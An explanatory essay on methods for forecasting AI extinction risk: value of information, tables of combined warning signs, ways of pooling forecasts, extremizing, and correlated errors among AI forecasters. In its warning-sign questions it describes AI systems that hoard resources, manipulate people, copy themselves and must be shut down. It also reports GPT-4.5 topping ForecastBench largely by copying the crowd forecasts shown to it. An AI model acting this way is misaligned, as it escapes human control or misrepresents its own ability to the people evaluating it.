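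The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees gave their own probability of extinction, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that probability a lot. They usually did this for three successive dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. The researchers turned the interviewees' suggestions into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters, all sceptical about extinction from AI, first spent about a minute answering each question, and later spent around 20 minutes on each question in a shorter list.

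To rank the questions, McCaslin and colleagues calculated each one's value of information (VOI), which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their forecast of U:

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + (1 − P(c)) × D(P(U|not c), P(U))

D measures the distance between a new probability *p* and an old one *q*:

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This distance is called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The formula weights how much each answer would change the forecaster's beliefs by how likely that answer is. A shocking event therefore scores low if it is almost impossible, as does a likely event that would barely change those beliefs.

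Someone who is nearly certain about U can't expect to learn much about it from anything. McCaslin and colleagues therefore divided each score by the most the forecaster could possibly gain, which is the value of learning U itself:

maximum VOI = −P(U) log P(U) − (1 − P(U)) log(1 − P(U))

The result is the share of the forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that the question would be expected to remove.

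For example, one superforecaster saw only a 0.5% chance that, by 2030, AI systems would lock large numbers of people out of their money, elections, housing or jobs. If that happened, the forecaster would have raised their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. So half of their total extinction risk came from futures in which this very unlikely event happened. The formula gives a score of 25%, by far the highest for this question. The other seven scores averaged about 0.5%.

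The researchers compared the 13 interview-based questions they tested with ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview-based ones were on average nine times as informative. Among later questions they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant. One platform question was whether an AI would pass a particular version of the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can pass for human in conversation. The superforecasters thought this 43% likely, but a pass would have raised their estimates of extinction risk by only about 10% on average.

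The platforms were not trying to find informative questions, so it is unsurprising that they did worse. The size of the advantage also depends heavily on one person's score of 25%. If that score had matched the average of the other seven, the ratio would have been about six instead of nine.

The scores were also unstable. For the 2030 questions, the superforecasters' quick and longer answers were almost uncorrelated (0.03). The person who gave the 25% score had given the same question only 1.8% in the quick round. Their score for a question on extinction-level pathogens fell from 43% to 1.2%, though the researchers had changed the question's wording between rounds. Scores for questions about 2050 and later were much more consistent.

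The same event can also move two groups' forecasts in opposite directions. The institute surveyed 11 experts concerned about AI, whose extinction estimates averaged 16.8%. The most informative question for them was whether, by 2070, the world would still lack a highly capable AI system that met tests of alignment, meaning that it reliably does what people intend. The absence of such a system would multiply the experts' risk estimate by 1.5 and the superforecasters' by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took this absence as a sign that nobody had built a system that capable, aligned or not.

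### Why the values of two questions don't add up

The five highest scores among superforecasters add up to 14.5%, but tracking those five questions would not necessarily remove 14.5% of the uncertainty about extinction. The value of two answers together is the value of one plus whatever value the other still has once the first is known. For example, if two questions always have the same answer, learning the second answer adds nothing.

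A table of combinations handles this correctly. These illustrative figures are for two warning signs:

| AI shut down for seeking power | AI kills over a million people | Probability | Extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 70% | 0.5% |
| Yes | No | 22% | 1% |
| No | Yes | 3% | 3% |
| Yes | Yes | 5% | 6% |

If developers shut down an AI for seeking power, the forecaster deletes the two rows in which that didn't happen and scales up the others to total 100%. The probability of a million deaths then rises from 8% to 19% and the overall extinction risk from 0.96% to 1.9%, and the two new figures are consistent with each other.

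In this table, answering the shutdown question would remove 2.9% of the uncertainty about extinction, and answering the deaths question would remove 7.2%. Adding them gives 10.2%, but the two answers together would remove only 8.1%. Multiplying the increases in risk also overstates the combined effect. A shutdown alone doubles the risk and a million deaths alone raise it about fivefold, so multiplying gives a tenfold increase if both happen, while the table gives a 6.25-fold increase.

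Adding the separate values can also understate the total. Suppose a catastrophe happens if and only if two independent conditions are met, each with a 50% chance. Learning whether one condition is met removes, on average, 38% of the uncertainty about the catastrophe. Adding the values for both conditions gives 77%, but learning about both removes all the uncertainty.

The experts interviewed often seem to have had combinations of conditions in mind. Of the 25 questions about alignment, ten joined different themes, mostly with "and". One of these required heavy spending on computing power, agreement among experts that alignment is very difficult, and too little political attention to safety. McCaslin and colleagues point out that separate forecasts for each condition don't show whether the conditions reinforce one another or overlap.

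### Four warning signs and sixteen futures

The institute followed up with a survey about combinations. It used four of the questions that superforecasters had found most informative:

- **Loss of access, by 2030:** AI systems prevent many people from using their money, voting, moving freely, going online, or getting certain housing or jobs.
- **Pathogens, by 2030:** a panel of experts considers an extinction-level pathogen possible within 70 years, and at least 30% of them think it could cost less than $5 million to make.
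- **Mass deaths, by 2050:** AI causes more than a million deaths that no human intended, and experts judge that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk of a repeat.
- **Power-seeking, by 2050:** developers have to disable an expensive AI system after it hoards resources, manipulates people, copies itself or does something similar.

Each of the four signs either happens or doesn't, which makes sixteen possible futures. Seven superforecasters gave the probability of each future and the risk of extinction in it. The probabilities had to add up to 100%. A spreadsheet then showed them the overall extinction risk that their answers implied, so they could see whether it matched what they believed.

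The overall risk in the combined answers was 0.94%. It would rise to about 10% (10.7 times as high) if all four signs appeared and fall to about 0.3% (0.3 times as high) if none did. The researchers also published a simpler version with only the pathogen and mass-death questions. The superforecasters gave a 2.82% chance that both events would happen, in which case their risk estimate would rise to 6.21%, or 6.6 times the starting level.

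A forecaster without this survey might try to work out the combined effect from the earlier one, in which superforecasters judged each sign separately. The average increases were 13.4 times for loss of access, 1.9 for pathogens, 23.2 for mass deaths and 2.4 for power-seeking. Multiplying them gives

13.4 × 1.9 × 23.2 × 2.4 ≈ 1,400

The average extinction risk in the earlier survey was 0.25%, so multiplying it by the increase for each of the four signs would give about 350%. Multiplying the odds instead keeps the answer below 100%, but still gives 78%, nearly eight times the risk the superforecasters gave when they considered the four signs together.

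Multiplication would be correct if the signs were independent, both overall and in the futures that end in extinction, but they probably aren't. An AI that kills a million people by accident and one that developers must shut down for seeking power could both result from the same alignment failure. Once one has happened, the other is less surprising and should change the forecast less.

Only part of the gap between 1,400 and 10.7 reflects this overlap, though, because a few extreme answers dominate the averages used as the separate factors. The person who expected a hundredfold increase from loss of access accounts for nearly all of the 13.4, since the other seven averaged no increase. One strong opinion also accounts for much of the 23.2 for mass deaths.

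Those two averages are incoherent even before anyone multiplies them. The superforecasters gave loss of access an average probability of 16%. Under the coherence rule, an event with that probability can multiply a risk by at most 6.25. Each person's own answers could still be coherent, because the people who expected the largest increases may also have thought the event least likely.

Replacing the extreme answers reverses the comparison. If loss of access has a factor of 1 (the average without the outlier) and mass deaths has a factor of 1.5 (the upper end of the middle half of answers on the later questions), the product of all four factors is about 7, which is less than 10.7. The published averages therefore can't show how strongly the signs overlap, or even whether they overlap more than they reinforce one another.

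The two surveys also started from different estimates. Forecasters assessed the separate factors in 2023 and the combinations between February and May 2024. In the meantime, one superforecaster had gone from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%, while the other five had not changed their estimates. With only seven people, a single answer of 4.2% brings the average to at least 0.6%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the two may have been reacting to events or to thinking through the scenarios.

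Even with both changes, the average of the individual estimates would be only about 0.8%. The rest of the rise to 0.94% probably comes from how the researchers combined the answers. They averaged the probabilities of the futures separately from the extinction risks, then multiplied the averages. This gives a higher figure when the people who see the greatest danger in a future also think that future is unlikely.

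A better test would use only the later survey. Each person's sixteen answers cover each of the four signs alone and in every combination, so a researcher could multiply a person's factors for the separate signs and compare the product with that person's answer for all four together. The institute has published the necessary data.

### Indicator lists and question clusters

Four signs produce sixteen possible futures, which is manageable, but each further sign doubles the number, so ten signs would produce 1,024. Most other methods save work by leaving out some of the links between events.

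Intelligence analysts who try to warn of attacks and crises use indicator lists, which set out the signs they would expect to see beforehand. They regularly check whether any have appeared. The list makes it harder to overlook a sign or explain it away afterwards. However, counting the signs that have appeared doesn't show how they are related. In Zlotnick's example of a border crisis, troop movements would add another tick to the list, although they were hardly informative after the earlier threats and alerts.

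Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, used indicators in a two-day workshop on AI policy in 2023. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030, and experts identified and ranked the developments that might lead to each one. About 20 participants then forecast questions based on the most important developments, and five or six people answered a typical question. Ranking shows which indicators deserve attention, but two near the top may have the same cause.

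Question clusters also link scenarios to forecasts. In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2021) proposed combining scenario planning, which imagines different futures, with estimates of how likely those futures are. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried this in its Foretell project. In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) describe three scenarios for the next five years, based on tensions between the United States and China and the fortunes of the AI industry. They broke each scenario into near-term predictors, then chose measurable questions for the public to forecast.

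CSET's *Introducing Foretell* recommends several measures for each predictor because no single measure captures it fully. Rising tension between the United States and China, for example, could show up in trade figures or in the chance of a military conflict in the South China Sea. Using several measures is sensible, and grouping the questions shows that they are meant to measure the same thing, but it doesn't show how much the second measure adds to the first. If a new tariff cuts both chip trade and overall trade, two measures have moved because of one decision.

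Foretell's successor, INFER, is now the RAND Forecasting Initiative. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman, sets out a newer method from RAND and Metaculus that breaks scenarios into drivers and signals and uses value of information to choose the questions. When a question resolves surprisingly, the organisers reconsider the scenarios, which makes it more likely that someone will notice when one event affects several parts of the analysis.

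If organisers score questions one at a time by value of information, two versions of the same question will both score well and may both end up on the list. McCaslin and colleagues dealt with this in their first selection by leaving out questions that closely resembled higher-ranked ones. Like merging rows in an ACH table, this removes obvious duplicates but doesn't help with partial overlap.

### Conditional pairs

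Metaculus also lets people forecast how two events are linked. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) uses the example of whether the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would fall below $1 trillion. Forecasters gave this a 56% chance if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached 5% of the market, and 44% if it did not. Two people who agree on how likely each event is may still disagree about how the events are connected, and their forecasts under each condition show that disagreement.

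A pair of conditional probabilities and the probability of the first event are enough to fill in a table like the one with two warning signs. Larger sets of questions are harder. The sixteen-future survey needed 31 separate numbers to cover four warning signs and extinction. A probability for each of those five events, plus one number linking every two of them, would supply only 15. The other 16 describe how three or more events interact.

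In August 2024 the institute posted its main question on Metaculus with four of the warning signs. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), the page for this series, lists four conditional pairs, each linking one sign to extinction. No pair links two signs to each other, so the series records how much each sign would worry forecasters but can't show how worried they should be when a second sign follows the first.

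A conditional pair does not show whether one event causes the other because, as Metaculus notes, a single factor may drive both. When developers shut down an AI for seeking power, a forecaster may reasonably raise their estimate of extinction risk because the event reveals that such systems exist, but preventing the shutdown would hardly make anyone safer. A policymaker who wants to know the effect of an action has to ask about the action itself. Even then, forecasters may take the decision to act as a sign of how dangerous the situation already was.

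### Network models of AI risk

A network model can represent a common cause, as the earlier network for mathematical proofs did. The most ambitious one for AI is Modeling Transformative AI Risks, by Clarke and colleagues. According to Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, it contains 26 factors that affect the probability of an existential catastrophe, directly or through one another. Each factor has its own smaller model.

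If all 26 factors were yes-or-no questions, there would be about 67 million possible combinations of answers. A network needs far fewer probabilities because it assumes that each factor depends directly on only a few others. If each depended directly on at most three others, the network would need no more than 208 probabilities. News about one factor then changes the probabilities of everything connected to it.

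Modellers simplify the problem by leaving out arrows, and each omission assumes that two things have no direct link. Convergence Analysis calls the approach relatively fragile because a lot of work must be done correctly at the start, and doubts that a simple diagram can capture such complex and unprecedented events. Forecasters may also disagree about which arrows to include. One who thinks competent governments handle every kind of crisis well might use a single factor for several AI risks, while another might treat each government response separately.

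Other researchers also reduce the number of combinations. In a study described by Convergence Analysis, Kilian and colleagues had 14 factors and more than 15 million possible scenarios. They surveyed experts and used a computer to find four scenarios that best represented clusters of the answers. In a study of European competition law and AI, Hua and Belfield mostly examined one factor at a time instead of all 486 combinations. This misses any effect that depends on two factors together. For example, people might prefer advanced AI to arrive later if it is hard to make safe, but sooner if making it safe is easy.

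| Method | What it records about links between questions | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator list | Which signs point to the same outcome | Whether one sign makes another likely |
| Question cluster | Which questions measure the same driver or scenario | How much each extra question adds |
| Conditional pair | How one event changes the probability of another | Interactions among three or more events, and causes |
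| Table of all combinations | Every link among the chosen events | Events not in the table, and causes |
| Network model | Direct links, common causes and chains of events | Any link the modellers did not draw |

### How accurate are conditional forecasts?

The superforecasters in the institute's study often gave incoherent answers at first. The survey software asked them to revise any answer that broke the coherence rule, and the researchers contacted those whose final answers still broke it. This removed the contradictions, but a forecaster can satisfy the rule by changing whichever of the three numbers is easiest to change, so the corrected answers may still be wrong.

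The rankings are also uncertain because so few people took part. No two questions in the main survey had average scores that were statistically significantly different. The eight superforecasters had just taken part in the institute's long debate with people concerned about AI, so they had heard many of the same arguments, and another group might rank the warning signs quite differently.

McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether people make accurate conditional forecasts, and that there is little experimental evidence on how best to ask for them. Conditional pairs can provide some evidence, but only slowly, because Metaculus scores only the forecast whose condition comes true. If a warning sign has a 6% chance of occurring, as mass deaths did in the institute's survey, its "if yes" forecast will go unscored 94% of the time. Getting 50 scored forecasts of what happens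 after such a warning sign would take more than 800 pairs.

More recent work has not filled this gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the tournament's near-term forecasts, but a person can predict two events well and still misjudge how one should change the probability of the other. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, May 2026) argues for bringing forecasting methods closer to structured analytic techniques, which would give analysts more reason to want tests of that judgment.

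McCaslin and colleagues suggest waiting until the answers to the institute's 2030 questions are known, then asking the same forecasters for a new estimate of extinction risk and comparing it with what they had said they would believe. This would test whether people can predict their own changes of mind. The test would be only partial, because a lot of other news will have reached the forecasters by then, and it would not show whether the changes were right.

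Researchers could learn more quickly by asking forecasters about pairs of short-term AI questions, such as how likely a model is to pass one test if it passes another. They could score hundreds of these forecasts within a year. The institute has already run a conditional-tree experiment on baseball games, which also resolve quickly. Good results on either subject wouldn't prove that anyone can forecast extinction, but poor results would be a strong reason to distrust the sixteen-future table.

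## How should forecasts be combined when forecasters share evidence?

Someone combining several forecasts into one probability has to decide how much each forecast adds to the others. The right combined probability can lie well outside the range of the individual forecasts when forecasters have separate evidence, but it should normally lie within that range when they have all read the same evidence, because then they differ only in how they interpret it.

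### Two experts, three answers

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a CSET paper, Andrew Lohn (2026) imagines two experts who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15% and 20%. Their odds are 0.15/0.85 = 0.176 and 0.20/0.80 = 0.25.

Suppose each expert started from even odds and then saw separate, conditionally independent evidence. An expert's likelihood ratio is their final odds divided by their starting odds, so here the ratios are 0.176 and 0.25. The combined odds are

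1 × 0.176 × 0.25 = 0.044, a probability of 4.2%.

This is lower than either forecast because both experts found evidence against a catastrophe, which brought them down from 50%.

Now suppose they both started from 10%, or odds of 0.111. The same forecasts mean that both found evidence *for* a catastrophe, with ratios of 0.176/0.111 = 1.59 and 0.25/0.111 = 2.25. The combined odds are

0.111 × 1.59 × 2.25 = 0.397, a probability of 28%.

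If they had started from 1%, the answer would be 81%. So nobody can combine independent forecasts properly without knowing where the forecasters started.

If the experts have read the same evidence and disagree only about what it means, there is no second body of evidence to add. Logarithmic pooling handles this case by taking the geometric mean of their odds:

√(0.176 × 0.25) = 0.21, a probability of 17%.

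Logarithmic pooling counts public evidence only once. If ten forecasters read about the same finding and each doubles their odds, it doubles the combined odds. Multiplying their ten likelihood ratios would instead raise the odds 1,024-fold.

Douven (2026) notes in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* that some researchers have defended this kind of averaging by assuming that forecasters are conditionally independent. But if they are, the analyst should multiply their likelihood ratios, and averaging would waste much of what they know.

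An ordinary average of 15% and 20% is 17.5%, almost the same as the logarithmic pool, but the choice of method matters much more when forecasts are far apart. The two groups in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk began with medians of 0.1% and 25%. The ordinary average of those medians is 12.6%, and the logarithmic pool is 1.8%. The ordinary average suits someone who thinks one group is right but has no idea which, while the logarithmic pool suits someone who thinks both groups have misread the same evidence by similar factors in opposite directions.

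### Evidence that is partly shared

Most forecasters share some of their evidence. For two people, the correction is simple if their private evidence is conditionally independent and they agree about what the shared evidence implies:

combined odds = A's odds × B's odds ÷ odds given the shared evidence alone

The division keeps shared information from being counted twice. Suppose the two experts started from 10% and both read a report that alone would raise the forecast to 12%, or odds of 0.136. The combined odds are 0.176 × 0.25 / 0.136 = 0.32, or 24%. If the report alone justified 15%, the first expert had nothing to add to it, and the formula gives the second expert's forecast of 20%.

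To use the formula, an organiser would have to ask each forecaster what probability they would have given after reading only the shared material. This is hard to answer accurately, but even a rough answer would show whether the right figure is closer to 17% or 28%.

### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

Lohn argues that a single probability is a poor way to describe AI risk because it mixes up randomness and ignorance. A die might have three hidden faces and three visible ones, one with a star and two blank. Lohn would give rolling a star a *belief* of 1/6, because one face definitely has a star, and a *plausibility* of 4/6, because only two faces definitely don't. A forecaster who assumed that the hidden faces resembled the visible ones would give it a probability of 1/3.

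For AI, this means dividing 100% among certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Belief is the first figure, and plausibility is that figure plus ignorance. To get a probability, Lohn divides the certainty that a catastrophe will happen by the sum of the two certainties.

Lohn uses this to suggest a possible explanation for the huge gap between the sceptics and the concerned participants. Both groups could have a belief in catastrophe of just 0.05%. The sceptics would arrive at a probability of 0.1% if they were also 49.95% certain that no catastrophe would occur, and the concerned group at 25% if they were only 0.15% certain of that. The groups would then disagree only about the strength of the evidence against catastrophe. Lohn doubts that they meant this, given the arguments they made, but a policymaker could find out by asking them how strong the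 evidence is on each side.

Lohn describes two rules for combining independent experts. Suppose the experts at 15% and 20% are certain about the rest, so that they assign 85% and 80% to no catastrophe. Both rules begin by multiplying each part of one answer by each part of the other:

- both say catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
- both say no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
- they conflict: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

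**Yager's rule** treats the conflict as ignorance, which gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. **Dempster's rule** discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so belief and plausibility are both 0.03/0.71 = 4.2%. That figure matches the answer from even starting odds because, as Lohn points out, ignorance works like an even prior in this system.

An analyst can also discount experts for unreliability. If the analyst considers both experts 30% reliable, Lohn multiplies their figures by 0.3 and assigns the remaining 70% to ignorance.

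| How the analyst treats the two experts | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant about the remaining 85% and 80% | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Certain that the rest is no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certain that the rest is no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| As above, but 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| As above, but 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| As above, but with the same evidence | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

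The last row reflects Lohn's remark that two experts who have reviewed the same articles about AI risk are not independent. With Dempster's rule, combining the two 30%-reliable experts reduces ignorance from 70% to 50%. Ten experts who all gave the first expert's answer would reduce it to about 4%. That drop would be reasonable if each expert had done separate research, but absurd if they had all read the same articles. Logarithmic pooling leaves ignorance at 70% however many experts are added.

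Lohn concedes that no rule is right for every case and that the rules can give very different, sometimes paradoxical, answers. Experts would still be trying to "quantify the unknowable", and they might do it less accurately than with probabilities because they have had less practice. Lohn mainly aims to communicate risk better, not to measure it more accurately.

Lohn also cites Judea Pearl, a computer scientist and frequent critic of these methods, in warning that belief and plausibility are not always lower and upper limits on a probability. For the two experts, Dempster's rule gives 4.2% for both, which looks precise, but the correct probability is 28% if the experts started from 10%. According to Lohn, Pearl still considers the concepts "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". They seem more useful for that than for combining forecasts, since an expert who reports 70% ignorance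 gives a policymaker information that a probability of 15% leaves out.

### Why tournaments make averages more extreme

Forecasting tournaments often adjust an averaged forecast by moving it closer to 0% or 100%, which is called extremizing. A common method is to raise the averaged odds to a power greater than 1. For example, an average of 70% has odds of 2.33, and squaring these gives odds of 5.44, or a probability of 84%.

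*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) summarises the research behind extremizing, which means pushing an average forecast closer to 0% or 100%. Satopää and colleagues (2014) developed a model in which one number controls how far to push the average. Baron and colleagues (2014) gave two reasons for extremizing. Probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%, so errors near either end tend to pull the average towards the middle. Forecasters also each have some information the others lack, and averaging their forecasts doesn't add that information together. Satopää and colleagues (2016) modelled overlapping information directly and tied the right amount of extremizing to how diverse the forecasters' information is.

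The effective-number formula for correlated measurements shows how much this matters. Suppose ten forecasters start from 50%, each sees one noisy signal, and all ten say 70%. If the errors in their signals follow a joint normal distribution and every pair has the same correlation, the right power is exactly the effective number of independent forecasters:

| Correlation between errors | Power | Combined forecast |
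|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 99.98% |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 82% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 74% |
| 1 | 1 | 70% |

Organisers can estimate the power from past questions, but that estimate may be too high for AI questions, on which forecasters probably share more evidence. For example, a power that works well when people follow different local news sources about an election will be too high when they have all read the same company's announcement.

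Extremizing can also push a forecast in the wrong direction. It moves forecasts away from 50%, whereas independent evidence should move them away from the forecasters' starting probability. Suppose two people start from a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe and each finds independent evidence that raises it to 3%. Together they should conclude about 9%, but extremizing their average by squaring its odds would give 0.1%. For rare events, an organiser should therefore extremize relative to the starting probability, if the forecasters can agree on one.

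Extremizing can make forecasts worse when a whole group underestimates the same trend, as happened in the XPT. Superforecasters and experts both gave less than 50% to all four AI results that later occurred, so any extremizing would have made all eight forecasts worse. Squaring the odds would have cut the superforecasters' probability of a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal from 2.3% to 0.06%, and the experts' from 8.6% to 0.9%. These four results are too few and too closely related to show that extremizing usually fails on AI questions.

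### Who was on the panels?

Published estimates of AI risk from superforecasters seem to confirm one another. The XPT's median for human extinction was 0.38%. Sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, most of whom were superforecasters, ended with a median of 0.12% for a somewhat broader catastrophe. The superforecasters in the conditional trees study averaged 0.25% for extinction, and the later survey of sixteen possible futures gave 0.94%.

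A source check shows how closely these studies are connected:

| Study | Forecasters | Link to the other studies |
|---|---|---|
| XPT, 2022 | 89 superforecasters and 80 experts | Supplied three interviewees for the conditional trees study |
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants | Follow-up to the XPT by the same institute |
| Conditional trees, main survey | 8 superforecasters and 11 concerned experts | All 8 superforecasters had been in the collaboration, and the experts came from its list of candidates |
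| Survey of sixteen futures, 2024 | 7 superforecasters | Drawn from the same 8 |

The collaboration's organisers deliberately recruited people sceptical of the risk, so the group's low estimates reflect that selection. The two later figures come from members of the same group. Only the XPT's 0.38% provides much evidence of what superforecasters in general think, and the other three figures shouldn't make anyone more confident in it.

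The same applies to the concerned experts. McCaslin and colleagues explain that these experts came through referrals from the project's funder and the effective altruism community, where many people worry about AI risk. The researchers interviewed a separate sample of 21 experts for the study, but again relied on their funders and their own networks for the first recommendations. Thirteen of the 21 put the risk of extinction above 10%, whereas the median AI expert in the XPT put it at 3%. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that their interviewees tended to give high risk estimates and did not represent AI experts in general.

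The three superforecasters who gave interviews had been especially active participants in the XPT. Anyone combining the XPT with the later studies also needs to know how many of the eight superforecasters in the main survey took part in the XPT. The Forecasting Research Institute ran all these projects, so it could find out by comparing the participant lists.

These links matter less for other findings. The XPT asked how likely extinction was, while the conditional trees study asked which events would change people's minds. Using some of the same people for both is a problem only if someone presents the second study as independent support for the first.

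The conditional trees study also shows that a forecast of what experts would say is a poor substitute for another expert's judgment. To save the experts' time, five of the researchers' colleagues and collaborators who knew the concerned group well guessed which questions its members would find informative. Their scores correlated only weakly with the scores the experts later gave.

### Copying a visible forecast

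People and AI systems often see a crowd's forecast before making their own. The clearest evidence of copying comes from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of how well AI models predict real events. Half its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and models on the main leaderboard see the crowd's current forecast.

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 led the AI models on these questions largely by copying the crowd forecasts it was shown. Its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those forecasts, matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and differed from them by a median of half a percentage point.

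AI forecasting has improved since then. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in its reply, *Not So Fast*, that nobody had examined whether the top systems were forecasting independently or just aggregating market prices.

*The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, the institute's own test models typically scored 51.5 without the crowd's forecast and 68.1 with it. Submitting the crowd's forecast unchanged would have scored 70.9. Of the entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

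Dominus also found that the superforecasters had seen the market prices, and that some referred to them in their explanations. The superforecasters still scored about 4.7 points more than a copier would have, so they probably added something beyond the market prices. But their agreement with the market is not independent support for the market's figure. A close match also does not prove copying, as Dominus stresses, because two accurate forecasters will often give similar answers.

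Copies distort an average by giving one forecast extra weight. Suppose a market's forecast is 20%, three AI systems copy it, and an analyst with separate evidence forecasts 60%. The average of all five is 28%, but counting the market's forecast only once gives 40%.

When forecasters have seen the same earlier forecast, the formula for shared evidence can correct for its influence if everyone records the forecast they saw. Suppose two people see a market at 10% and repeat it. Multiplying their odds and dividing by the market's odds gives 0.111 × 0.111 / 0.111 = 0.111, so the combined forecast stays at 10%. If separate evidence leads them to say 15% and 20% instead, the same calculation gives 28%.

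A simpler precaution is to collect private forecasts before showing anyone the crowd's, as the XPT did. Metaculus hid the crowd's forecasts in its 2025 Quarterly Cup, according to a comment by Stewart on the Effective Altruism Forum. Hiding them permanently would deprive forecasters of useful information, as the test models' scores show. Organisers could instead collect a second forecast after revealing the crowd's view. They could then use the private forecasts to judge how much independent support an answer has, and the later ones to get the most accurate figure.

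Even private forecasts may rest on the same articles. Bastani and colleagues also warn that more capable AI systems may look up prediction markets without being told to, so hiding a forecast on one website may not stop them from seeing it.

### Do AI forecasters make the same mistakes?

Asking several AI models the same question may add little independent evidence, because their errors can be highly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 Metaculus questions whose outcomes were known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. By the effective-number formula, a correlation of 0.77 makes three models worth about 1.2 independent ones.

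The correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors exaggerates how similar their forecasts are. Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose two forecasters give unrelated random answers to questions about coin flips, averaging 50% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their errors will have a correlation of 0.86, although their forecasts are uncorrelated. Spiro compares the models' 0.77 with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but this is fair only if the earlier research measured errors in the same way.

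All three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by an average of 7, 12 and 14 percentage points, which is a stronger sign of a shared fault. Averaging their forecasts would leave a bias of 11 points. Spiro also tested whether the models' mistakes had spread to Metaculus forecasters after the launch of ChatGPT and found no clear effect, but with only 179 suitable questions, the test could easily have missed a small one.

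In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic avoided the problem of shared outcomes by comparing five models' forecasts directly with each other on 113 questions. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar answers, while Grok 4 and a model specially trained for forecasting differed more. The researchers then tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among the models. The best combination used two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

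Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy by itself, but leaving it out lowered the team's score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points because the other could replace it. Aitchison and colleagues did not calculate confidence intervals, so the order of the models is more reliable than the size of the differences.

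Douven found a similar pattern among 15 models. A formula fitted to past questions gave more weight to models whose errors differed from the rest, and a model's own accuracy hardly affected its weight. This formula was the best method on 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended, but its Brier score of 0.241 was only slightly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Scores on Douven's scale are half those on the scale used for the Good Judgment Project.

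Douven also found that logarithmic pooling did worse than ordinary averaging for the ten larger models, scoring 0.360 against 0.312 (lower is better). Logarithmic pooling gives more influence to forecasts close to 0% or 100%, which is a disadvantage when models are confident and wrong. So even when forecasters share all their evidence, an organiser should check how well calibrated they are before choosing logarithmic pooling.

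Better models may share more of their errors. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) cites a study of more than 300 language models in which the larger and more accurate ones had the most correlated errors, even across companies. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites two 2025 studies with the same conclusion. One of these may well be the study of 300 models, so the two papers may not be independent confirmation. The finding is about language models in general and may not apply equally to forecasts.

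Combining models can still help. Peng and colleagues compared 70 AI forecasters in 16 groups on ForecastBench questions. In 11 groups, at least one pair of weaker forecasters matched or beat the strongest one, but with about 70 pairs per group, this could easily have happened by chance. Adding more models did not consistently improve the results. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that combinations rarely beat the best single forecaster in a tournament on business ventures. Even combining the best human with the best AI model produced worse forecasts than using that model alone. However, an organiser often doesn't know in advance which forecaster will be best.

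Giving models different evidence may improve a combined forecast more than adding models. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) cites research in which AI agents with separate sets of evidence avoided herding and revised their forecasts more substantially than agents with identical evidence. It recommends that researchers report how much the agents' evidence overlaps. For a question about AI progress, one agent could read METR's work, another Epoch AI's experiments and a third the mathematical proofs. Their forecasts would then rest on largely separate findings, though the agents would still share any assumptions they picked up from similar training data.
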